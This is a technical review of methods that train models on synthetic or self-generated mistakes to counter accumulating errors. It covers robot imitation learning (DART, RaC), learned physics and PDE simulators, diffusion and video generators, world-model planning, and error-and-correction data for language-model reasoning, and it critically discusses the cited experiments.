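To alter a demonstration after recording it, a developer must work out what the sensors would have recorded and what the correct action would have been. This is feasible for a car in a lane but much harder for a robot arm reaching into a full cupboard. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) instead adds noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The robot actually goes slightly off course, its cameras record the result, and the expert shows how to get back.

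This requires new demonstrations from an expert who can control a robot that doesn't follow commands exactly. It also limits how bad the mistakes can be, because collisions on a physical robot would be real. Bansal and colleagues could include collisions because they only had to draw them.

Laskey and colleagues fit the noise to the learner's errors as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations with an initial level of noise.
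2. Train the learner on them.
3. Compare the learner's action with the expert's in the demonstrated states.
4. Give the noise the same pattern as these differences, scale it, collect more demonstrations and train again on everything.

The pattern is a covariance matrix, which records how large the errors are in each control and which errors occur together:

Σ = average of (learner's action − expert's action)(learner's action − expert's action)ᵀ

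If the learner's typical error is three times as large in turning as in moving forward, DART's noise will be too. The scaling is needed because the learner makes larger errors in use, when the robot has already drifted, than in the states the expert visits. DART's synthetic mistakes therefore match the learner's own in size and direction. But the noise is equally strong at every step, even where the learner makes more mistakes, so a robot that always turns too late at one corner gets no extra practice there.

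In simulation, the learners had to make four walking or hopping figures move forward. DART did as well as DAgger on all four, while plain behaviour cloning did worse on two. During data collection on Humanoid, the most complex figure, DART's noise lowered the expert's score by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran scored over 80% below the expert. This matters because a real robot can be damaged while it is still learning.

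Four people then taught a real robot to push aside objects in a cupboard to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and 30 more for each method.

| Noise in the later demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 49% |
| Three times the variance of the learner's errors | 79% |
| Six times the variance | 72% |

The lower noise level gives a gain of 30 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a 62% improvement relative to behaviour cloning. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher level may have been too hard for the human teachers to handle. They also point out that noise can't help when the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

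### Why plain noise can be enough

In the earlier one-dimensional example, a learner can't tell from clean demonstrations whether the system turns a deviation x into ρx + a or −ρx + a, where a is the correction. Seeing an expert correct one small deviation is enough to tell. If noise pushes the system to x = 0.1, an expert who removes the deviation in one step chooses a = −0.1ρ in the first system and a = 0.1ρ in the second.

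Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a general version of this. Let σ be the size of the noise, and suppose half the demonstrations are clean and half noisy. Then

squared error in use ≤ constant × (T / σ²) × squared error on the demonstrations

The error thus grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T, even in systems where it could grow exponentially with clean demonstrations alone. The proof assumes that the system, the expert's actions and the learner's actions all change smoothly with the state, and that disturbances fade while the expert is in control. More noise improves the bound, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the two policies are.

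The noise doesn't have to be fitted to the learner, because both the noise and the learner's errors affect the system through actions. If the system magnifies errors in some direction, it magnifies noise in that direction too, so the demonstrations contain the most practice where errors would grow fastest. They contain little practice in directions where disturbances die out, but the learner needs little there.

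The robot carries out the noisy action, but the training data must contain the action the expert intended. When Zhang and colleagues recorded the noisy actions instead, the results were catastrophic on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running figure. Some demonstrations must also be free of noise. In most systems, pushes to the left and right don't cancel exactly, so noisy runs centre on a slightly different path from the expert's. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner trained only on noisy runs can have an error that more runs won't remove.

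On Half-Cheetah, this method matched DAgger and DART after one round of data collection, without running the learner. On Humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Laskey and colleagues had found that plain noise did badly on the same kinds of task and concluded that it needs fitting. But they set the standard deviation of their plain noise to 1 for every control, while the strong noise that Zhang and colleagues describe for Half-Cheetah changed each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Plain noise may therefore have failed in the earlier work because it was too strong, rather than because of its shape.

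Adding noise to demonstrations is most useful in systems that are unstable without the expert. In stable systems, action chunking (carrying out several planned actions without new observations) is often enough. Action chunking worked in a simulated task of hanging up a tool but failed badly on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task.

### Experts who use more than the current state

The theory assumes an expert whose action depends only on the current state, but people's actions also depend on what came before. Someone fitting a peg into a hole may pause for a second to check that the peg is straight. The camera image is the same at the start and end of the pause, but the right action changes from waiting to pushing. A learner that sees only the latest image can't tell how long it has been waiting and may wait forever.

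In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested noise on a simulated robot that picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. The expert was a program that imitated a person by pausing, following hidden plans and making repeated attempts at alignment. Between 60% and 90% of the demonstrations were clean. In the rest, the researchers added noise to the actions the robot carried out but recorded the intended ones. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 5 mm, compared with commanded movements of 25 mm.

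Moderate noise raised the success rate both when the robot looked again after every action and when it carried out eight or more actions at a time. Too much or too little noise lowered the success rate, as did too few clean demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues saw no clear shift in favour of robots that look again often, although they had expected one because errors would accumulate less.

Zeng and colleagues don't regard this as a clean test, for reasons that also apply to human teachers. Their expert works in stages and keeps track of which stage it has reached. If noise pushes the robot back across the boundary between two stages, the expert continues with the later one. The data can then contain two different actions for nearly identical states, although they expect this effect to be small. Speed or earlier images would normally help the learner infer what the expert is doing, but under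 noise they also reflect the random pushes, so the team gave the learner only one image and no speed.

Another problem arises when a learner predicts several actions at once. The expert chooses the second action in response to the state that a noisy first action produced, but the learner's target pairs that second action with the clean first action. The expert's corrections can therefore look like random variation in the targets, and the mismatch is worst for the later actions in a sequence.

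### When the way back isn't simple

Goff and colleagues found that the flaws in warped images grow with the shift, and that their policy learned to use these flaws to predict the correct action. Real camera images don't have these flaws, so this strategy doesn't work on the road. To discourage it, they added noise that limits how much information the image-processing part of the network can pass on. Warping also works only for movements of up to about 4 m, and it can't show how other drivers would respond. If the car swerves towards another car, the other car still moves as it did in the recording.

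Tasks with a lot of physical contact are harder still. Moving a car half a metre across an empty lane changes only its position, but if a gripper shifts a few millimetres while pushing a table leg into a socket, it can jam the leg or knock it loose, and returning the gripper to its old position doesn't put the leg back. Such sudden changes violate the theory's smoothness assumption. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Zeng and colleagues adjusted the noise to the precision needed at each stage, which requires knowledge of the task.

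There can also be several good ways to recover. A car facing an obstacle might pass on the left or the right. If the training data contain both and the learner minimises its average squared error, it will aim between them, straight at the obstacle. A formula that always picks the same side avoids this, but it may contradict what human drivers do in the other examples. In merging and similar situations, the best action also depends on how other drivers react. Bansal and colleagues suggest that learning to handle these situations may require exploration in a simulator with realistic traffic.

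### Corrections from people

A person can demonstrate how to recover when no formula can compute it. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The training states come from the robot's own mistakes, so they match what it will meet in use, but somebody has to supervise every run.

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the person does after taking over from the robot. Usually the person continues the task from wherever the robot ended up. In RaC, the person first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then completes the current part of the task, and the run ends there. Someone hanging up a shirt, for example, would pull it away from the hanger and start again instead of trying to fix a bad attempt.

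Backing out undoes progress, so an ideal expert would rarely demonstrate it. Hu and colleagues found recovery in only 3.68% of the runs in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. But backing out is often easier to learn than the task itself. For example, laying a shirt on a table is easier to learn than hanging it, because the shirt can lie in many acceptable ways but fits on a hanger in only a few. A robot that can back out reliably can then try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.5, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

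Hu and colleagues tested RaC on hanging shirts, sealing airtight lids and packing takeaway boxes with a real two-armed robot, and on a simulated assembly task. It outperformed earlier methods with a tenth of the data-collection time. It also did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections, which also start from the robot's own mistakes. So what the robot is taught to do after a mistake matters, as well as which mistakes it trains on.

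Corrections can't make up for information that the learner doesn't receive. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on the table-leg task, adding 40 corrections each time. The robot got better at inserting the leg and screwing it in. But when it had learned from the expert with pauses and hidden plans, it still sometimes got stuck lining up the leg again and again, because the corrections came from the same expert and contained the same ambiguity. Giving the robot a longer history worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best policy given 12 to 20 images succeeded 93.2% of the time while carrying out at most three actions before getting a new image. The best policy given two images reached 90.6%, but only by carrying out six actions at a time.

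## Does added noise keep simulators and video generators stable?

A simulator of splashing water can drift off course as a car or robot can, even though it doesn't choose actions. It computes one short time step, uses the result as its next input, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, so a small error can affect every later step. Many developers train such simulators with added noise, much as robot researchers disturb their demonstrations. But there is no expert to demonstrate a recovery, so the correct target has to come from the recorded data.

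### Noise in a particle simulator

In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate conventional simulators of water, sand and a sticky material they called goop. The network treats the material as thousands of particles. It predicts each particle's acceleration from the particle's last five velocities and the positions of its neighbours. A fixed rule then adds the acceleration to the velocity and the velocity to the position.

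The network was trained only on single steps. In a rollout, its first prediction leaves the particles slightly out of place, perhaps closer together than they would be in real water. Its training data included no such states, so its next error may be larger, and the errors can build up quickly.

To prepare the network for this, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues added small random amounts to the input velocities and shifted the positions to match. They also adjusted the target. Suppose a particle moves at a steady 1 unit per step through positions 0, 1 and 2, and should reach 3 next. Noise raises its last velocity to 1.2, which puts it at 2.2 instead of 2. The trainer could then choose among three target accelerations:

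| Target acceleration | Next velocity (should be 1) | Next position (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the recorded value) | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| −0.2 (restores the velocity) | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| −0.4 (restores the position) | 0.8 | 3.0 |

They restored the velocity, which leaves the particle 0.2 units out of place but stops the error from growing. When they tried restoring the position instead, the simulator did worse. One likely reason is that the particle can return to its place in a single step only by taking on a wrong velocity, which then causes new errors.

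They also varied the amount of noise in tests on goop. An intermediate amount gave the most accurate rollouts, although more noise always made single-step predictions worse. They compared four noise patterns: noise on the latest velocity only, the same noise on all five velocities, independent noise on each, and a random walk, in which the noise builds up from one time step to the next. The random walk, which they designed to resemble the build-up of errors in a rollout, gave the best rollouts. Most other design choices, such as the number of layers in the network's components, made little difference.

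With the chosen noise, the typical error along each axis was about 4% of the container's width for goop over 400 steps and 13% for water over 1,000 steps. Water is chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and a simulation can look realistic while individual particles are in the wrong places. The simulations remained plausible over thousands of steps.

Training on the simulator's own rollouts would match its real errors better than adding noise does. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues object that this takes more computation and, in their experience, may not carry over to longer runs as well as noise does. They also warn that a network trained to get whole runs right could learn a shortcut. If every training example shows a pendulum released from rest, the network could store the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions and use it to stop the pendulum there on each swing. This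 would fail for a pendulum that started with a push.

*Simulating Liquids with Graph Networks* (2022), however, replicates the method on another fluid simulator and concludes that feeding the network's predictions back to it during training makes the noise unnecessary. Noise is still used because it needs no rollouts. For example, the simulator in *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) trains on single steps with a little Gaussian noise.

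### The pushforward trick

Random noise is only a guess at the errors a simulator will make. Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, used the simulator's own error instead. Their networks solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change over space and time. Their method, the pushforward trick, works as follows:

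1. Take the correct state at one time step.
2. Let the network predict the second state.
3. Feed that prediction back in and let the network predict the third state.
4. Compare the result with the correct third state, and adjust the network only for its error in the second prediction.

Brandstetter and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary single-step loss. Because of the restriction in step 4, the network can't lower the added loss by changing its first prediction. The restriction made training faster and apparently more stable. They weren't sure why, but thought it might keep the errors large enough to be useful for training.

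The network's errors can also be systematic, unlike random noise. If it blurs a sharp wave front a little at every step, it can learn to sharpen blurred fronts. But it can't repair errors that aren't visible in its input. For example, a front that is sharp but slightly too far to the left may look correct.

Brandstetter and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake on a version of Burgers' equation in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. They ran each solver for 1,000 steps, or 16 seconds of simulated time, and counted it as failed once its average error exceeded 10% of the largest correct value. Networks trained with the pushforward trick lasted far longer than those trained without it. Training with Gaussian noise appeared to do worse than training with no noise. It made the runs more stable but less accurate.

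This comparison includes results for only one noise strength, a standard deviation of 0.01. The choice of strength mattered a lot for the particle simulator, so a better one might have narrowed the gap here. Even with the pushforward trick, solutions increasingly diverged after about 8 seconds, twice the length of the training examples.

Another of their methods, temporal bundling, has the network predict several time steps at once, much like action chunking in robots, so errors feed back less often. They applied bundling and the pushforward trick to an existing network type, the Fourier Neural Operator, and compared it with a version trained on ordinary multi-step rollouts. On the finest grid for the shock problem, the accumulated error was 11.93 with ordinary rollouts and 0.54 with the two methods. Training exposed both versions to their own errors, so the details of the training must matter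 as well, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two methods.

The network's own errors can also be too large to learn from. *BubbleML* (2023), a set of multiphysics simulation benchmarks, reports that the pushforward trick failed when used in every training iteration. The developers therefore applied it with a probability equal to the share of training completed (50% at the halfway point) and used Gaussian noise in the other iterations. Scheduled sampling gradually raises the share of the model's own tokens for a similar reason.

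### Repeated denoising

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. To train one, developers mix a real image with noise and ask the network to predict the noise:

noisy image = √a × real image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for almost pure noise. In training, the network's input always contains a real image, but in use the input is the result of the network's previous step, so any errors in that step carry over. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Sangineto and colleagues, 2023) identified this mismatch as exposure bias.

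To measure how the errors build up, they added noise to real images and had a model trained to denoise in 1,000 steps remove it. They scored the results by FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). The FID was 0.98 after 100 denoising steps and 3.54 after 1,000. This increase probably overstates the effect of accumulated errors, because images that need more steps also start with more noise, which leaves less of the original to recover.

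Their remedy adds a second, weaker noise to the training image:

perturbed image = √a × real image + √(1 − a) × (noise + 0.1 × extra noise)

The target is still the first noise alone. Including the extra noise in the target, which amounts to training on slightly noisier images, gave worse results than using no perturbation. The FID scores below compare ordinary training with input perturbation, using either 1,000 or 80 denoising steps.

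| Images | Ordinary, 1,000 steps | Perturbed, 1,000 steps | Ordinary, 80 steps | Perturbed, 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 2.99 | 2.76 | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 3.60 | 2.87 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| LSUN (towers) | 3.39 | 2.68 | 4.17 | 2.95 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.60 | 1.31 | 3.75 | 2.67 |
| FFHQ (faces, 128 pixels wide) | 9.65 | 2.98 | 17.00 | 6.89 |

Perturbation helped in every case. On all the image sets except CelebA, the perturbed model was better after 80 steps than the ordinary one after 1,000. Adding perturbation requires changing only two lines of code and no extra computation per training step.

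It is less clear why adding noise works. Ning and colleagues measured the network's errors and found that they followed a normal distribution at each step, so Gaussian noise imitates them reasonably well. To keep the method simple, they used a constant noise strength of 0.1 instead of matching it to the size of the error at each step. They also tried two ways of making the network's predictions change more smoothly with its input, without adding noise. On CIFAR10, these lowered the FID from 2.99 to 2.80 and 2.82. Adding noise lowered it to 2.76, so most of that gain was possible without synthetic mistakes.

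The mathematics suggests another explanation. The network can't separate the two noises, so an ideal network would learn to estimate the total noise and divide it by 1 + 0.1², or 1.01, making its prediction about 1% smaller than that estimate. A later method, Epsilon Scaling, also rescales the predicted noise, but does so during image generation and needs no retraining.

### Mistakes in the right direction

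In *MixFlow Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the errors of such models typically run in one direction, with a partly generated image tending to resemble training images from an earlier, noisier stage. For example, an image that should be half finished might look most like one that is 45% finished. The researchers call this slow flow, and it grows stronger later in the process.

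MixFlow gives the network an image from a noisier stage but labels it with a later stage. In the most common version of the models it trains, each training image lies on a straight line between pure noise and the real image, and the network predicts the direction along that line. The direction is the same at every stage, so the target is still correct for the noisier image.

The following FID scores are for a network with 130 million parameters that generates images of a requested class. Li and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and tuned the competing ones.

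| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.97 |
| More training of the usual kind | 17.96 |
| Time-Shift (changes the stage label during generation) | 18.12 |
| Epsilon Scaling | 17.18 |
| Input perturbation | 17.01 |
| MixFlow with both noisier and cleaner images | 18.25 |
| MixFlow with noisier images only | 15.64 |

Training on images from noisier stages lowered the FID by 2.3 points, but adding cleaner ones made the model worse than it was before, because they represent mistakes it rarely makes. Li and colleagues suggest that input perturbation has the same weakness, because random noise sometimes makes an image resemble one from a cleaner stage. Input perturbation and Epsilon Scaling score about the same, as expected if both work mainly by shrinking the predicted noise.

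The gain from MixFlow was smaller for a much stronger image generator, whose FID fell from 1.51 to 1.43. MixFlow also raised the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5's score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their written descriptions, from 0.64 to 0.69. The same amount of ordinary training left the score unchanged.

Other recent methods use the model itself to produce the mistakes. *ReflexFlow* (2025) and *Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) simulate one generation step during training, much like the pushforward trick, and the second also teaches the model to steer back. Because the simulated step starts from a correct state, it reproduces the error from a single step but not the error that builds up over many. *SOAR* (2026) takes states from the model's own rollout and trains the model to correct them.

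### Video built on its own frames

Many video generators produce a few frames at a time by denoising, then use them as the history for the next few. Errors can therefore build up within each group of frames and from one group to the next. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) sorts the training methods by the history they use. Teacher forcing uses real frames and is still the standard first stage. Diffusion Forcing and related methods use deliberately degraded real frames, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Self Forcing uses frames the model generated.

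In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model generate each training video from its own earlier frames, then scored the video as a whole. This avoids comparing individual frames with a recording they no longer match. If a ball rolls left in the generated video but right in the recording, the next recorded frame is the wrong target, but the generated video as a whole can still be realistic. Ranzato and colleagues scored complete texts for the same reason.

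Generating whole videos during training takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues therefore use a model that needs only a few denoising steps, and they limit how far the learning signal travels back through those steps. Li and colleagues note that the method would take too much computation for standard diffusion models with many steps. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that the training program also treats earlier frames as fixed. The model learns to continue from flawed frames, but it doesn't learn from the damage in later frames to avoid the flaws that caused it. Scheduled sampling and the pushforward trick have the same limitation.

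The resulting model generates video in real time on a single graphics processor, with a delay of under a second, and matches or exceeds the quality of much slower models. It can also generate videos longer than those it was trained on by storing information about only the most recent frames. Later methods aim for videos that last minutes.

Even when training on generated frames removes the mismatch, colours can still shift and images can still blur, according to *Trajectory Forcing*. These errors propagate without exposure bias. For example, a model that makes each group of frames slightly redder than the last will eventually produce a red picture, even if it was trained on many reddish histories.

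### Do better rollouts lead to better plans?

Some robots and programs use a simulator to choose their actions. They simulate many possible action sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted score, based on a measure such as distance to a goal. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training the simulator on its own rollouts lowers its prediction error without improving the choice of actions.

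If a simulator's predicted cost for every plan is within g of the true cost, a planner that picks the lowest predicted cost will choose a plan at most 2g worse than the best one. The simulator can underestimate the chosen plan's cost by at most g and overestimate the best plan's cost by at most g. The average error on recorded data doesn't limit g when plans lead to states outside those data. Suppose every recording shows a robot pushing a block gently. The simulator may predict gentle pushes perfectly and still wrongly predict that a violent shove will land the block on its target. The planner will tend to choose plans with such errors because their predicted costs are too low.

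By the same argument, rollout training corrects errors only in states that the data cover. Neither teacher forcing nor rollout training covers the states that mislead the planner, so switching to rollout training should not change the planner's success rate.

The theorem about rollout training needs several assumptions:

- The planner considers actions that lead outside the recorded data.
- The training rollouts stay inside the data.
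- Training on covered states leaves the predictions for other states unchanged.
- Success depends only on how badly the simulator underestimates the cost of bad plans.

The first is realistic for many planners, but the second is doubtful. A model's predictions are slightly wrong, and exposure bias arises because these errors take the model to states that the data don't contain. Rollout training therefore covers some states just outside the data. But the actions in these rollouts still come from the recordings, so the model doesn't learn what happens after a violent shove.

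The third assumption doesn't hold for neural networks in general. They use the same parameters for all states, so training on one state can change the predictions for another, for better or worse. The fourth assumption treats an upper bound as an exact relationship. Even if the worst possible error stays the same, better predictions for the other plans can help the planner choose well.

You and colleagues make the same unsupported inference in an earlier step. They prove that a simulator can be perfect on the data and arbitrarily bad elsewhere, and conclude that the correlation between prediction error and success approaches zero. But the proof shows only that such simulators can exist, not that training usually produces them.

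Their experiments don't support the strong claim either. They trained simulators for two tasks, with three training runs for each method. The average success rate in the navigation task was 88.0% with single-step training and 88.7% with rollout training. In an object-pushing task, it rose from 84.7% to 91.3%. The individual pushing runs scored 84%, 78% and 92% with single-step training and 92%, 90% and 92% with rollout training, so much of the difference comes from one weak run. With so few runs, the improvement may be due to chance, but the results aren't evidence that rollout training has no effect. They also report that the simulator's estimated sensitivity outside the data built up less with rollout training, although the theorem assumes that errors there stay the same.

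There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that accuracy on the states the planner could reach is more closely related to success than prediction error on recorded data. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.62 for the former and only 0.02 for the latter. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the runs have the same order on both measures.) Among the three single-step runs in the pushing task, the highest prediction error was only about 16% above the lowest, so there was little variation to correlate with success. In artificial systems, plans went wrong only when actions could lead to states outside the data and the simulator's errors grew in those states.

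Developers should therefore test a simulator on the states its planner will reach, not only on recorded data. You and colleagues recommend collecting data on actions that the recordings lack, or penalizing plans that stray far from the data. Input noise could help near the recorded states, but a gentle push with a little noise added is still gentle, so it doesn't teach the simulator about very different actions. This problem is specific to planning. A simulator of falling water has no planner to exploit its errors, so it mainly needs to handle the states that its own small mistakes produce.

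## Does inserting wrong steps teach language models to correct themselves?

Worked maths solutions have an advantage over ordinary text because the correct step is usually still known after a mistake. If the model writes that 4 + 7 is 12, the right total is still 11. A trainer can therefore insert a wrong step into a correct solution and teach the model to notice and retract it, much as developers of self-driving cars shift a car sideways and teach it to steer back. One team got large gains with this method, but another got almost none.

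### A wrong step, an admission and a correction

Wu and colleagues, who tried the driving recipe on language models in 2025, give 1234 × 5678 as an example. Their solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and then adds the results. In the first addition, 9872 + 86380, the leftmost column comes to 9 (an 8 and a carried 1). The program that inserts errors changes this 9 to a 10, so the total becomes 106252 instead of 96252. The training text then contains these steps:

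| Text in the solution | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|
| 1234 × 8 = 9872, and the same for 7, 6 and 5 | yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 106252 | no |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | yes |
| 96252 + 740400 = 836652 | yes |
| 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652 | yes |

Loss masking takes care of the second row. If h is the history before the mistake, w the wrong step, m the admission and c the correct step, the loss for this part of the solution is

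−log p(m | h, w) − log p(c | h, w, m)

Without masking, there would be a third term, −log p(w | h), which would push the model towards making the mistake.

The first term trains the model to recognise an error, and the second trains it to correct one. A model can learn to recognise errors without learning to correct them.

### Errors in pretraining data

The best results for inserted errors come from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on word problems written by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school and in each of its studios. The arithmetic is easy, so the difficulty is finding an order for calculating the quantities. Models most often go wrong by starting to calculate a quantity before they have all the values it depends on.

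The program inserts errors that imitate this. Before each sentence of a solution, with probability r, it starts a sentence about a quantity that can't be calculated yet, breaks off and writes a marker that means "go back". It then makes the same random choice again, so several false starts can follow one another. The average number of false starts per sentence of the solution is r/(1 − r), or 0.25 for r = 0.2 and 1 for r = 0.5. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data saw fewer problems.

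The table gives the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct. The first two columns of results are for the longest problems in two test sets. These problems needed more operations than any problem in training.

| Error rate r | 23 operations (up to 15 in training) | 32 operations (up to 21 in training) | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
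| 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |
| 0.5, with errors masked | 94.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |

At the highest error rate, failures on the 23-operation problems fell from 22% to about 6%. Both figures, like those in every other row, are the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating text.

Masking made little difference, and the models didn't learn to make mistakes. To explain why, Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. At r = 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one only about 0.06, so a model that picks the most probable text still picks a correct one. Models trained with r = 0.2 used the marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

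In most real texts, no program can tell which steps would be wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore tried two cheaper kinds of error. One uses a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution, although that quantity may already be ready, in which case starting on it isn't a mistake. The other uses any quantity in the problem that the solution hasn't mentioned yet. These are the averages over all tests, compared with 91.8% for error-free training:

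| Error rate r | Real errors | Quantity from a later sentence | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

At low rates, inserting quantities from later sentences worked about as well as inserting real errors. At r = 0.5, where real errors helped most, it hurt performance badly. At that rate, the marker often follows a good start, which probably teaches the model to abandon good steps.

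### Can fine-tuning do the same?

Ye and colleagues also took models pretrained on error-free solutions and trained them further on solutions with r = 0.2. Before this further training, the average was 91.8%. With LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model and training small added matrices, it was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the size of the matrices and on masking. Masking mattered more here, raising the average from 85.2% to 90.5% with the smallest matrices. Updating all the parameters gave an average of 96.9% but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

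The paper concludes that errors and corrections belong in pretraining, but its evidence supports a narrower claim, since full fine-tuning did work. The version of LoRA it tested changed only the embeddings and part of the attention layers, so it may have failed because it couldn't change the right parameters.

A test of larger models gives a more hopeful picture of fine-tuning. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and compared how often the model still reached the right result:

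blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own answer) / (success after the same error from the user)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its success rate when an error appears in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that succeeds 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after the same error in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections reduced it by 76%, while adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training.

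These models could evidently already correct many of the errors and only needed help starting. Ye and colleagues' models had no corrections in their training data before fine-tuning, so they had to learn how to correct errors. An earlier survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that fine-tuning for self-correction works with large amounts of data and that nobody had explored small amounts.

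But Tsui's main result concerns errors that somebody else inserted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as the user's mistakes. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these. They may not have known the right answers to the rest, in which case a reminder to check would not help.

### Errors in fine-tuning data

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In the Sudoku solutions, each move fills a cell for which only one number is still possible.

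One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. The other trained on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by an acknowledgment of the error and a correction. Wu and colleagues designed the multiplication errors after looking through mistakes that fine-tuned models had made. Half of the addition errors were wrong carries, and the rest changed digits or added a random amount.

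The inserted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the models with error training continue. Some of these errors came from the program that inserts them. Others came naturally from the version of the model that had trained on correct solutions. The models recognised far fewer of the natural errors:

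| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Corrections fell even further. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones.

The natural errors come from an otherwise identical model without error training, so they are not quite the tested model's own mistakes. The two models probably go wrong in similar places, but the one with error training may already avoid some of the other's errors. The scoring is also strict, because the model must flag the error in the next step and correct it in the step after that. A silent repair or a late correction counts as a failure.

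Wu and colleagues found that inserted errors added little to ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks. They also write that training on inserted errors doesn't match the performance of reinforcement learning, but their experiments don't show this, because they didn't train any model with reinforcement learning.

### Unfamiliar errors or hard steps?

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the errors in training and the errors that models make, although they had tried to avoid one. For each of a set of natural multiplication errors, they ran the program that inserts errors 10,000 times at the same step. For over 95% of these natural errors, the program produced exactly the same error at least once.

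This check is easy to pass. A program that produces the error once in 3,000 tries would pass about 96% of the time, yet the model would hardly ever practise on that error. The check also covered only multiplication, so it provides no evidence about the fall in recognition from 94% to 8% in Sudoku. Half of the errors inserted in Sudoku were invalid moves, such as a second 3 in a row, and the other half were moves into cells where several numbers were still possible. If natural errors are mostly of the second kind, which is harder to spot, recognition would fall for that reason alone.

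A stricter measure supports their explanation. The inserting program gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in about 70% of Qwen's cases, compared with about 30% of Gemma's. Recognition in multiplication fell by 22 points for Qwen and by 63 for Gemma, so the model with the better match kept more of its skill. But two models are limited evidence, and Qwen is a specialised maths model.

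Natural errors also differ from inserted ones in where they occur. The program inserts errors at random steps, while a model goes wrong mostly at steps it finds hard. Suppose 95% of steps are easy and the model gets them right 99% of the time, and the other 5% are hard and it gets them right 40% of the time. Then 76% of its natural errors fall on hard steps. If a correction is just a fresh attempt at the same step, the model succeeds after 96% of the inserted errors but only 54% of the natural ones, even if the two kinds of error look the same.

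Wu and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, which may account for part of the drop. Difficulty explains the failed corrections better than the failed recognition, since checking a Sudoku move is usually easier than finding one. To separate the two explanations, they could insert invented errors at the steps where the clean-trained model goes wrong. If the models recognised these errors, difficulty couldn't be the main problem.

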